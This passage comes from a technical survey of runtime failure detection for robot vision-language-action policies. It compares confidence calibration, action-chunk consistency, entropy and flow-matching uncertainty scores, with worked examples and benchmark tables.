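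The evidence for motion weighting is weaker. On Object and Goal, the search set α to 0.05, which almost ignores uncertainty during reversals, the opposite of the intended effect. The gripper received the maximum weight on all four suites. Settings chosen on Spatial worked fairly well on the other suites, with AUROCs of 0.780 on Object, 0.819 on Goal and 0.715 on LIBERO-10.

On Object, the full method had a much higher AUROC than the plain average but classified fewer test rollouts correctly (69.2% compared with 74.4%). The threshold that worked best on the first half of the rollouts evidently did not carry over well.

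Taking a maximum over windows also tends to give longer rollouts higher scores. If each window independently has a 2% chance of a high reading unrelated to failure, a rollout with five windows has a 9.6% chance of at least one, and a rollout with ten has an 18.3% chance. Failed LIBERO rollouts are longer, and Tang and colleagues do not describe cutting rollouts to equal length. Some of the gain from windowing may therefore come from rollout length, and the AUROCs are not directly comparable with SAFE's.

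### Learning success from the sequence of probabilities

Averages and windows apply a fixed formula. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues instead train a small network to turn the probabilities seen so far into a chance of success. They evaluate it with a sequential Brier score, which is the ordinary Brier score computed at each time t:

BS(t) = E[(f(h_t) − Y)²]

Here h_t is the history up to time t, f(h_t) is the predicted chance of success, and Y is the eventual outcome. The value function minimizes this score, so methods for learning value functions can also calibrate success predictions.

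The simplest way to train f is to label every step with the final outcome. Their method, temporal-difference calibration (TDQC), uses the outcome only at the last step and otherwise pulls each prediction towards the next one. For a rollout of T steps, the loss is

Σ_{t<T} (f(h_t) − f⁻(h_{t+1}))² + (f(h_T) − Y)²

where f⁻ is an older copy of the network, updated periodically to keep training stable.

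Suppose ten attempts pass through the same stage B, and eight of them succeed. One of the two failures had first passed through a stage A that no other attempt visited. Labeling every step with the final outcome trains the network to predict a 0% chance of success at A, based on that one attempt. TDQC trains it to predict 80%, B's success rate, because A led to B. This estimate is better if B is the same situation however the robot reached it, but worse if the robot did lasting damage at A that doesn't show up in the network's inputs.

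For OpenVLA, the network receives the ten highest probabilities in each of the seven action dimensions at every step. On LIBERO-10, Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained on seven tasks and tested on the other three, repeating this with 21 random splits. They also used recordings from two physical robot arms, a WidowX and a Franka. Their UniVLA and the UniVLA that Zollo and Zemel tested are different models. The table shows results on held-out tasks for networks that received only token or action probabilities. The constant forecast is the Brier score for always predicting the model's overall success rate.

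| Model and tasks | Brier: constant forecast | Brier: final-outcome labels | Brier: TDQC | AUROC: final-outcome labels | AUROC: TDQC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.250 | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.344 | 0.192 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.085 | 0.152 | 0.107 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.240 | 0.158 | 0.141 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
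| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.243 | 0.228 | 0.53 | 0.57 |

OpenVLA's probabilities do contain information about failure. On the same held-out LIBERO-10 tasks, fixed formulas such as average probability and average entropy had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.56, similar to SAFE's baselines, but a trained network reached 0.73. AUROC was computed only up to the length of each task's shortest rollout, so the longer running time of failures did not directly affect the scores.

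Almost all of that gain came from training on outcomes, since training with ordinary labels gave 0.72. TDQC made a larger difference for UniVLA and for OpenVLA on the WidowX. But its Brier score for UniVLA was still worse than that of the constant forecast, which is hard to beat when a model succeeds in over 90% of attempts. On the Franka, the ranking was only slightly better than guessing.

The method can also use hidden states, but the results are mixed. For SAFE's recurrent detector on OpenVLA, TDQC improved the Brier score on held-out tasks from 0.255 to 0.218 but lowered AUROC from 0.69 to 0.65. For π0, it improved the Brier score from 0.172 to 0.097 and AUROC from 0.65 to 0.83.

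The network may learn patterns specific to its setting. A predictor trained on OpenVLA's LIBERO-10 attempts had an AUROC of only 0.54 on the WidowX recordings, and its Brier score of 0.413 was far worse than that of a constant forecast. The approach needs recorded successes and failures from conditions close to those in which the robot will work.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also used the predictor to choose actions. At each step, OpenVLA generated ten candidate actions, a simulator computed the immediate result of each, and the robot took the one with the highest predicted chance of success. On three held-out tasks, this raised success from about 42% to 55%, compared with 50% for a predictor trained on ordinary labels. Comparing candidates only when the predicted risk of failure was substantial cut the extra computation by almost half but slightly lowered success. A physical robot would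 need a learned model of its surroundings in place of the simulator.

### Training the policy's own confidence on outcomes

Godwin changes the policy itself, so that its token probabilities are higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. CalVLA takes pairs of observations from the same task, one from a success and one from a failure, at nearly the same fraction of their total length. If c⁺ is the average top-token confidence in the successful attempt and c⁻ in the failed one, the loss is

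L = [max(0, 0.2 − c⁺ + c⁻)]²

The loss is zero when the successful attempt's confidence is at least 0.2 higher than the failed attempt's. If the confidences are 0.70 and 0.65, the loss is (0.2 − 0.05)² = 0.0225, and training pushes them apart. Because the loss compares attempts at the same task, the model can't reduce it just by being less confident on hard tasks.

Godwin trained OpenVLA on 11,378 pairs from 350 LIBERO-10 starting configurations and tested it on another 100. With the least certain action dimension as the score, the AUROC, averaged over steps 130 and 260, rose from 0.45 before training to 0.73 afterwards. With the average over all dimensions, which the loss trains directly, it reached 0.74. The failed observations used in training all came from the last 130 steps of their rollouts, but this AUROC was still 0.70 at step 130 alone, so what the model learned about late failure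 carried over to earlier stages.

The policy itself did not improve. It succeeded in 58 of the 100 test configurations before training and in 58, 54 and 53 after three separate training runs, an average of 55. A drop that small could be chance, but the training could plausibly have done real harm. The loss trains the policy to be less confident in every action in the last part of a failed attempt, including correct ones, and changing the probabilities can change which action is most probable. Godwin tried adding a penalty for departing from the original policy, but the selection procedure chose the version without it.

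A simpler alternative is to train a linear probe on the policy's hidden states without changing the policy. The probe had an AUROC of 0.64 on the same test. CalVLA's AUROC was 0.096 higher, with a 95% interval for the difference from −0.011 to 0.202, so the two may be equally good. On the 50 validation configurations, the probe scored higher, at 0.70 compared with 0.63 for CalVLA. The probe has 4,097 trainable parameters, compared with about 8.4 million for CalVLA, and it cannot make the robot's actions worse.

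## Tests of agreement between successive action chunks

OpenVLA's token probabilities describe one small movement at a time. A confidence estimate for an action chunk would have to cover many movements and account for anything that might happen before the robot processes new images. A chunk's smoothness doesn't show that it is correct, because all its actions come from the same images and can share the same error.

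Chunking also offers a new signal. Where successive chunks overlap, comparing their predictions shows whether the policy is keeping to its plan.

A policy can keep to its plan while failing, for example by steadily carrying an empty gripper to the shelf. Its action chunks would look consistent, so the signal is most useful for policies that keep changing plans when they fail.

### A worked example

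Suppose a policy predicts six gripper positions along a tabletop, in centimeters, and the robot executes the first three. At time 0, the policy predicts positions 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. At time 3 it predicts again, so times 3 to 5 have two predictions each. The table shows the old chunk and two possible new ones.

| Time | Old chunk | New chunk, plan kept | New chunk, plan reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
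| 3 | 4 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 6.1 | 1 |

The simplest score is the mean squared difference over the overlap. It is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01)/3 = 0.02 when the policy keeps its plan and (1 + 9 + 25)/3 ≈ 11.7 when it reverses. Huang and colleagues use this score in ActProbe, averaged over all action dimensions, and call it temporal consistency error.

Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, take the absolute difference instead and divide it by the distance the new chunk covers during the overlap. Their score, action chunk consistency (ACC), is

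ACC = (1/D) Σ_d (1/v_d) × mean |a_old,d − a_new,d|

where D is the number of dimensions and v_d is the range of the new chunk's overlapping actions in dimension d. A higher score means less agreement, despite the name. In the example, the mean absolute differences are 0.13 and 3, and both new chunks cover 2 centimeters, so the scores are 0.07 and 1.5. If the gripper were creeping forward by only 0.2 centimeters, the same mismatch of 0.13 would score 0.67, because a small disagreement matters more in a delicate movement. A minimum value for v_d stops the score from exploding when the robot is almost still.

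A robot's plans also change during successful runs, so Seligmann and colleagues smooth the score, which reduces false alarms but delays detection. Each new value is 90% of the previous smoothed value plus 10% of the latest reading. Starting from 0.07, a single reading of 1.5 raises the smoothed score only to 0.21, but ten in a row raise it to about 1.0.

### Comparing many possible plans

A single pair of chunks can disagree by chance. If a policy could pass an obstacle on either side, one noise sample might give a left-hand path and the next a right-hand one, even though how it represents the situation has not changed. STAC (statistical temporal action consistency), by Agia and colleagues, avoids this by sampling many chunks at each replanning step and comparing the sets from successive steps.

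Let a and a′ be overlapping actions drawn from the old set, and b and b′ from the new one. One of the distances they use, maximum mean discrepancy, is

D = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

where k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/β) is a similarity that equals 1 for identical actions and approaches 0 for very different ones. The parameter β sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

Suppose all left-hand paths are nearly identical, as are all right-hand paths, and the two groups are far apart. If both sets are split evenly between left and right, the three averages are all 0.5, so D = 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0. If every new chunk instead takes the same third path, far from the other two, D = 0.5 + 1 − 0 = 1.5.

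STAC is based on the idea that a policy's plan implicitly forecasts what the robot will see next. In familiar situations the forecast should be roughly right, so new plans should resemble old ones, but in unfamiliar situations it is more likely to be wrong, and the plans diverge. STAC sums D over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold, set at the 95th percentile of the totals from successful rollouts. Calibration therefore requires no failed rollouts.

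Agia and colleagues tested STAC on diffusion policies, which also turn noise into action chunks but were each trained for a single task. In PushT, a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block into position, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm) above 90%. In a task where two robots close a box, it detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes. Detectors that measured how unfamiliar the images were did much worse on this task. When the box had unusual dimensions, they raised an alarm in every rollout, including the 41% in which the policy succeeded.

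### Steady policies that make no progress

STAC works badly when the policy fails consistently, for example by stalling or by placing an object in the wrong spot. When changes to the scene mainly caused such failures, STAC detected only 44% of them.

Agia and colleagues therefore paired STAC with an external vision-language model and called the combination Sentinel. The model receives a video of the attempt so far, a description of the task, the elapsed time and the time limit. It is prompted to write questions about the robot's motion, answer them, and then judge whether the attempt is failing. Sentinel raises an alarm if either detector does. It detected 93% of the same failures, with a 7% rise in the false positive rate.

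GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, needed the video to tell success from failure in the box-closing task. Given only a single image, it labeled every rollout a failure. It took 14 seconds on average to answer a video query, too slow to stop a collision but fast enough to notice a stalled robot. In the experiments, it checked each rollout only twice.

On a physical robot pushing a chair under a table, with ten successful and ten failed attempts, the results were:

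| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Average detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.8 s |
| GPT-4o watching video | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.9 s |
| Sentinel | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 9.6 s |

Twenty attempts are too few to rank the detectors reliably, but the combination is sensible because the video model does not depend on the policy's plans. It can in principle detect that the robot is confidently moving the wrong object. Agia and colleagues aim to detect failures as they occur, not to predict them.

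### What a running total measures

Adding up distances makes STAC sensitive to the length of a rollout. Suppose successful attempts take 20 replanning steps with an average distance of 0.05, for a total of 1. A failed attempt with the same average distance that runs to a limit of 40 steps reaches a total of 2 and would trigger an alarm, even though its plans were no less consistent.

Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, tested this by replacing the running total with a sum over a sliding window of recent steps. The running total was sometimes more accurate, but it raised alarms much later. It did best on tasks where failures lasted much longer than successes, and they conclude that it detects failures mainly by their length. On PushT rollouts that Agia and colleagues had recorded, STAC with a sliding window had a balanced accuracy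 of 71%, well below the original figure. The two groups also chose thresholds differently, so length may not explain the whole gap.

### Several good options

Römer and colleagues also object that STAC can register an inconsistency when the policy has only made a necessary choice. In the obstacle example, suppose the old chunks are split between left and right, but by the next replanning step the robot has started to go left, so all the new chunks go left. The distance is then 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

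Measuring how much the sampled actions vary has a similar flaw. If half of the sampled grasps are at one handle of a pot and half at the other, 20 centimeters away, their standard deviation is 10 centimeters, although either grasp would work. If the samples are instead scattered evenly over an 8-centimeter stretch of the rim, their standard deviation is only 2.3 centimeters, although they don't favor any particular place to grasp.

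Entropy ranks these two cases the other way round. If we divide the space into 1-centimeter cells, the samples at the handles fill two cells equally, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The scattered samples fill eight cells equally, which gives 3 bits. Römer and colleagues call their version action-chunk entropy (ACE). At each replanning step, the computation is:

1. Sample a batch of chunks from the policy and convert the actions to positions of the robot's hand.
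2. For each future time step i, divide the space into cells of a fixed size, set from successful rollouts, and find the fraction p_c of samples in each cell c.
3. Compute the entropy at that time step, E_i = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c.
4. Add up E_i over all the time steps in the chunk.

Treating the time steps separately keeps the number of cells manageable. ACE compares samples from the same moment, so it needs many samples but no overlapping chunks. It also relies on good options being distinct. If a robot can grasp a rod equally well anywhere along its length, a competent policy may spread its samples along it and have high entropy.

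The full detector, FIPER, combines ACE with a measure of how unfamiliar the scene is. To get this measure, FIPER trains a small network to match the outputs of a fixed, randomly initialized network on observations from successful rollouts. The error between the two networks tends to be larger on unfamiliar observations, so it is used as a novelty score. FIPER raises an alarm only if novelty and entropy are both high over recent steps. The averages below cover three simulated and two real tasks, again with single-task policies. Detection time is a fraction of the maximum episode length, averaged only over failures that the detector caught.

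| Detector | Failures caught | False alarms | Detection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAC, sliding window | 52% | 17% | 0.42 |
| ACE | 92% | 44% | 0.25 |
| Novelty | 89% | 55% | 0.18 |
| FIPER (ACE and novelty) | 92% | 35% | 0.30 |

ACE catches far more failures than STAC, but it also raises more than twice as many false alarms. Part of the difference comes from the thresholds. Römer and colleagues chose the window length and threshold type that scored best for each method on the test tasks, which gave STAC a stricter type than ACE. STAC's balanced accuracy was still lower, at 68% compared with 74%, and it caught only 9% of failures in a block-sorting task with many valid orders of action. FIPER, which requires both of its signals to raise an alarm, had a balanced accuracy of 78%. Requiring both removed some false alarms and led to almost no additional missed failures.

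### Plan changes and unfamiliar features in VLAs

Sampling dozens of chunks from a VLA with billions of parameters takes a lot of computation. VLA-FAIL, the detector by Seligmann and colleagues, uses only the chunk that the policy produces anyway. It combines ACC with a measure of how unusual the policy's internal features are, and raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Neither score requires training on failed rollouts. The detector added 1 millisecond to π0.5's 77-millisecond computation.

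The second score, last-layer Mahalanobis distance (LLMD), uses the features just before the layer that turns them into actions. Each future action in a chunk has its own feature vector f_s. After training the policy, Seligmann and colleagues run it over the training data and record the mean μ_s and covariance Σ_s of the features at each position s. While the robot is running, the score is

LLMD = max_s (f_s − μ_s)ᵀ Σ_s⁻¹ (f_s − μ_s)

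The squared Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the training average, taking account of which features normally vary together. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the average in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 4 and 80, because the features normally rise and fall together.

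In a flow-matching head, the features also depend on the random starting noise, so Seligmann and colleagues always compute them from the same noise sample, at the first denoising step. Changes in the score then reflect changes in the observation. Keeping separate statistics for each position in the chunk also mattered, probably because predicting later actions requires different features.

They tested π0.5 and X-VLA, a smaller model with 0.9 billion parameters, on six real-world tasks. They trained each model on 100 demonstrations per task, then tested it in ordinary and altered scenes. The robot had to stack small blocks (Blocks), put red cubes in a drawer (Drawer), nest one cup inside another (Cups), complete a series of steps in a toy kitchen (Kitchen), stand one T-shaped object on another (Stack T), and put a cup of a named color in a toy mixer (Mixer). They also ran more than 2,300 rollouts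 per model on each of the four LIBERO-Plus suites.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of failures caught. A perfect detector scores 1. Random guessing scores about the failure rate rather than 0.5, so the table lists that rate too.

| Model and tasks | Failure rate | ACE | STAC | ACC | LLMD | VLA-FAIL |
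|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Blocks | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| π0.5, Drawer | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| π0.5, Cups | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| π0.5, Kitchen | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| π0.5, Stack T | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| π0.5, Mixer | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| π0.5, average of six real tasks | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
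| X-VLA, average of six real tasks | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus average | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus average | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Seligmann and colleagues argue for the combination because neither signal is reliable on every task, but on these averages ACC alone does slightly better in all four settings. Adding LLMD mainly speeds up detection, and mainly for X-VLA. They measure detection delay across all thresholds, counting a missed failure as detected at the very end. On LIBERO-Plus with X-VLA, the delay was 0.27 for ACC and 0.18 for the combination, and with π0.5 it was 0.46 for ACC and 0.47 for the combination.

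The two signals catch different failures. ACC works well when the robot makes fast, jerky movements in an unfamiliar situation, as in Blocks and Kitchen. LLMD tends to do better when the robot keeps retrying the same action or falls back on a default movement that does not suit the scene. LLMD can detect a failure before the movement becomes erratic, but its performance can depend heavily on the fixed noise sample. For π0.5 in Kitchen, the 95% interval over three noise samples ran from 0.41 to 0.82.

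STAC was almost perfect for X-VLA in simulation but worse than guessing for the same model on real robots, a reversal that is hard to explain. Seligmann and colleagues suggest that ACC has fewer false alarms than STAC when a policy chooses between options, because it compares only the plans that the robot actually follows, but that does not account for the reversal. Seligmann and colleagues also gave STAC 32 samples per step, while Agia and colleagues had found that tasks with many valid actions needed 256.

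On the real robots, every episode ran to the time limit even after a success, so the outcome could not be inferred from episode length. Time could still affect the scores, because successful robots returned to their starting position and stood still, while failing ones could keep moving and so had more chances to produce a high score. Seligmann and colleagues describe running episodes to the time limit only for the real tasks, so episode length may also have affected the LIBERO-Plus results.

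A good ranking did not always lead to a useful alarm. With thresholds set from 20 successful rollouts, VLA-FAIL detected 89% of π0.5's failures in Kitchen but only 33% in Mixer. It raised no false alarms in Mixer, so the threshold there was probably too strict. A single unusual success among the 20 can make it too strict.

Seligmann and colleagues acknowledge that VLA-FAIL can also miss failures in which both the features and the actions stay consistent, such as when the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction. Changing the threshold would not fix this. The runs in which π0.5 fetched soup after being told to fetch salad dressing could be failures of this kind. An external vision-language model, like the one in Sentinel, might catch them.

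### A small network trained on two action features

ActProbe learns from labeled successes and failures instead of applying a fixed formula. At each replanning step, it receives the temporal consistency error from the worked example and the chunk magnitude, the square root of the sum of the squared commands in the chunk. For example, four one-dimensional commands of size 1 give a magnitude of 2, and four of size 3 give 6. Huang and colleagues include magnitude because normal progress tends to involve small, smooth movements, while large corrections often come before a failure.

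A recurrent network with about 24,000 parameters combines these features over time and outputs a probability of failure. It also receives the fraction of the time limit that has elapsed and an encoding of the instruction. It needs neither extra samples nor access to the policy's hidden states, so it could work with a closed model that outputs only actions.

Huang and colleagues tested five combinations of policy and environment: π0 and OpenVLA on LIBERO-10, GR00T and π0.5 on single-stage RoboCasa tasks, and π0.5 on multi-stage RoboCasa tasks. All the trained detectors used the same training rollouts, up to 50 per task. The table shows AUROC over the first quarter of each rollout, on tasks held out from detector training. The multi-stage setting had no held-out tasks. The table uses the non-recurrent version of SAFE, which takes hidden states as input, and a simplified version of STAC that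 compares single chunks and requires no training.

| Policy and environment | ActProbe | SAFE | STAC, single chunks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.714 | 0.589 | 0.652 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.738 | 0.679 | not applicable |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.763 | 0.615 | 0.738 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.738 | 0.710 | 0.660 |

ActProbe averages 0.738, compared with 0.648 for SAFE. On tasks seen in training, including the multi-stage ones, its lead shrinks to about 0.01. Huang and colleagues argue that hidden states mix the robot's behavior with the scene's appearance, so a small detector learns details that do not carry over to new tasks. The untrained STAC score supports this explanation, since it beats SAFE in two of the three settings where both apply.

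ActProbe's advantage comes partly from the instruction as well as from action features. In a test on five categories of GR00T tasks, removing the instruction cut AUROC from 0.823 to 0.628 on coffee-making tasks and from 0.725 to 0.612 on pick-and-place tasks. SAFE outperformed ActProbe without the instruction in both categories. The early-detection scores may also benefit from elapsed time, because the first quarter of a failed rollout usually lasts longer than that of a successful one.

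The real-robot results are weak. Huang and colleagues ran GR00T on a humanoid robot and applied detectors trained in simulation to the recordings. ActProbe was right in 11 of 24 trials, compared with 5 for SAFE and 1 for single-chunk STAC. A detector that always raised an alarm or one that never did would be right in at least 12 of the 24 trials, depending on which of the two did better, so these results don't show that ActProbe's alarms would be useful on this robot.

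Huang and colleagues also used ActProbe to save simulation time while training GR00T further by trial and error. They retrained ActProbe as GR00T improved and used it to stop attempts that looked likely to fail and start new ones. GR00T reached the standard method's final success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. Some of that saving came from separately changing the simulator to restart immediately after each success instead of sitting idle.

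### When chunks do not overlap

If the robot carries out each chunk in full, successive chunks don't overlap, so STAC and ACC have nothing to compare. In Seligmann and colleagues' tests, ACC became less accurate as the overlap shrank, but it kept some ability to detect failures even when chunks shared only one action. Short overlaps may have contributed to π0.5's poorer results on LIBERO-Plus, where its chunks had only 5 actions, compared with 20 for X-VLA.

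Replanning more often creates more overlap but requires more computation. A longer overlap is not always better. Agia and colleagues suggest leaving out the last actions of a chunk if they vary a lot from sample to sample, because that variation can hide a real change of plan.

OpenVLA predicts only its next action, so its successive predictions never overlap, and ActProbe replaces the consistency error with the squared difference between one action and the next. This measures how jerky the movement is, not whether the policy has changed its plan, so the 0.738 for OpenVLA is not evidence about agreement between chunks. For a policy that executes its chunks in full, a detector can still use signals from a single replanning step, such as ACE, LLMD or chunk magnitude.

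## Uncertainty in flow-matching action heads: theory and tests

The action head provides another signal at a single replanning step. The velocities that a flow-matching head computes while it forms a chunk depend on which other chunks it could have produced. Researchers have built several uncertainty scores from these velocities, and most require less computation than sampling dozens of chunks. The mathematics behind the scores also explains why an attempt can fail even when its score is low.

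### Why the head gives no ready probability

A flow-matching head outputs only a sample, the finished chunk, but it does imply a probability density over chunks. If the partly formed chunk follows a path x(s) from noise at s = 0 to the finished chunk at s = 1, the log density of the result is

log p(x(1)) = log p0(x(0)) − ∫ div v(x(s), s) ds, for s from 0 to 1

Here p0 is the noise density, v is the velocity field, and div v is its divergence, the sum of ∂v_i/∂x_i over all D numbers in the chunk. Where neighboring paths draw together, the divergence is negative and the density rises. For example, if the flow squeezes a one-dimensional range of noise to a tenth of its width, the density becomes ten times higher.

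This calculation is slow. A chunk of 50 seven-dimensional actions has D = 350, so an exact divergence needs 350 derivatives at every denoising step, or 3,500 over ten steps. Römer et al. (2026) rule it out for flow-based policies because it requires too much computation in high dimensions.

Even an exact density would not be a probability of success, because it reflects how demonstrators tended to move, as a token probability does. It can also exceed 1, and it changes with the units of measurement.

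### The velocity formula

Each training example mixes a demonstrated chunk x1 with random noise x0:

x_s = s × x1 + (1 − s) × x0

The direct route from x0 to x1 has velocity x1 − x0, and the network learns to predict this velocity from x_s, s and the observation. Many pairs of chunk and noise give the same x_s, so the network cannot tell which pair it came from. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average over all of them:

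v(x, s) = E[x1 − x0 | x_s = x]

When x_s = x, the mixing formula gives x0 = (x − s × x1)/(1 − s), and so x1 − x0 = (x1 − x)/(1 − s). Taking the average gives

v(x, s) = (E[x1 | x_s = x] − x)/(1 − s)

The expectation is the posterior mean, which is the average of the demonstrated chunks that could have produced x, weighted by how likely each one is given x. At every step, the head moves the partly formed chunk towards this mean at a speed that would bring it there at s = 1.

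Suppose a chunk is a single number, the position of a grasp, and every demonstration for the current observation has the same value a. The posterior mean is then a at every step, and the path is

x(s) = a + (1 − s) × (x0 − a)

This is a straight line with constant velocity a − x0. Rao and colleagues prove that the same is true for whole chunks, and that it holds exactly even with the few steps that real heads take. The derivation does not depend on whether a is the right action. If a = 1 and the noise is 0.5, the velocity is 0.5 throughout, whether the grasp at 1 is on the red mug the person asked for or the blue one next to it.

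Now suppose that half of the demonstrations have the value +1 and half have −1, because a pot has two equally good handles. With Gaussian noise, the likelihood of x given a target a is proportional to exp(−(x − s × a)²/(2(1 − s)²)). The ratio of the likelihoods for +1 and −1 is exp(2 × s × x/(1 − s)²), which gives

E[x1 | x_s = x] = tanh(s × x/(1 − s)²)

The table follows a path from x0 = 0.5 in four steps. The last column shows the velocity when +1 is the only target.

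| s | Position | Posterior mean | Remaining variance | Velocity, two targets | Velocity, one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.97 | −0.28 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.00015 | 2.30 | 0.50 |

With two targets, −1 and +1, the action first drifts towards their average, 0, then turns round and speeds up towards +1. Starting from noise of −0.5, it would end at −1 instead. An attempt with this irregular path can be certain to succeed, since both handles may work, and one with the steady path can be certain to fail, if its only target is the blue mug.

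The remaining variance in the table is the uncertainty about the finished action, given the partly formed one. In general, it follows from how the velocity changes with position:

Cov(x1 | x_s = x) = ((1 − s)³/s) × (J + I/(1 − s))

J is the matrix of derivatives ∂v_i/∂x_j, and I is the identity matrix. With a single target, J = −I/(1 − s) and the covariance is zero. An ideal velocity field therefore encodes the full spread of possible actions, but not which of them would work.

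### Denoising acceleration

Calculating J is expensive, so Rao and colleagues use a shortcut. Their score, denoising acceleration, measures how much the velocity changes along the one path that the head follows anyway:

1. Run the head as usual and keep the velocity v_t from each denoising step.
2. Over the first p steps, add up the sizes of the changes from one velocity to the next.
3. Divide by the average speed over the same steps, so that the score doesn't depend on how far the noise was from the finished chunk.

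As a formula,

accel_p = p × Σ ‖v_t − v_{t−1}‖ / Σ ‖v_t‖

where the first sum runs over t = 1 to p − 1 and the second over t = 0 to p − 1. With all four steps of the example, the score is 4 × 2.80/3.56, or about 3.1, for two targets and 0 for one. The method needs no training, no extra samples and almost no extra time.

To check that the score reflects uncertainty, Rao and colleagues compared it with the spread of resampled chunks, measured as the largest distance between any two chunks for the same observation. They tested four VLAs and a toy model on LIBERO, RoboCasa and D3IL, a simulated obstacle-avoidance task. SmolVLA is a compact VLA, and VLA-JEPA adds a model of how the scene will change. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the chunks have the same order under both measures and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The first value uses the whole denoising path, and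 the second uses the number of steps that gave the highest correlation.

| Model | D3IL | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 0.83, 0.84 | 0.54, 0.79 | 0.38, 0.68 |
| SmolVLA | 0.73, 0.83 | 0.52, 0.64 | 0.64, 0.82 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.62, 0.64 | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.57, 0.59 |
| VLA-JEPA | not tested | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.55, 0.59 |
| Toy model | 0.68, 0.73 | not tested | not tested |

All 12 correlations are positive, so a single path recovers much of the ranking that resampling gives. The second numbers are somewhat inflated because the step count was tuned on the same chunks.

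Leaving out the end of the path improved the correlation in 10 of the 12 settings. Near s = 1, dividing by 1 − s magnifies small movements of the posterior mean, so the velocity can change sharply when little uncertainty remains. In the worked example, the largest change comes at the last step, when the choice between the two targets is practically settled. Rao and colleagues leave out the final step for failure detection.

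They also prove that, for small spreads of a fixed shape, the expected score grows in proportion to the variance of the target. To a first approximation, the score depends only on this variance. It therefore can't distinguish one broad cluster of actions (a vague plan) from two narrow clusters (a choice between two good grasps) when their overall variance is the same.

The proof concerns the average over random noise, and a single path can miss uncertainty entirely. Suppose the height of a grasp is certain but its left-right position follows a bell curve. If the left-right component of the starting noise is exactly 0, the average value of the noise, the path is straight and the score is 0. An exact 0 has zero probability, but values close to it also give low scores. Because each replanning step uses new noise, a detector is unlikely to keep getting these misleadingly low scores for long.

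### Denoising acceleration as a failure detector

Rao and colleagues compared the score with eight others in eight simulated settings and on a real two-armed robot. Every detector kept a running sum that rose while its score was above its normal level and fell towards zero otherwise, and it raised an alarm when the sum crossed a threshold. They set the threshold from successful rollouts (50 in simulation and 8 on the real robot), aiming for false alarms in 10% of successes. The table shows the share of failures that five of the detectors caught. Straightness is the direct distance from noise to finished chunk divided by the length of the path. STAC and ACE are the sampling methods from the previous section.

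| Policy and tasks | Acceleration | Straightness | SAFE | ACE | STAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| SmolVLA, LIBERO | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| VLA-JEPA, LIBERO | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| SmolVLA, RoboCasa | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
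| GR00T N1.7, RoboCasa | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| VLA-JEPA, RoboCasa | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| π0.5, real robot | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

Denoising acceleration has the best average, but its lead over SAFE comes entirely from the real-robot results. Over the eight simulated settings, SAFE averages 0.67 and acceleration 0.66. SAFE learns from labeled attempts, and Rao and colleagues gave it 16 successes and 16 failures in simulation but only three of each on the real robot. With so little data, its results also varied much more from run to run. The comparison is a good reason to use acceleration when labeled failures are scarce, but we can't infer much from it about how acceleration would compare with a well-trained SAFE.

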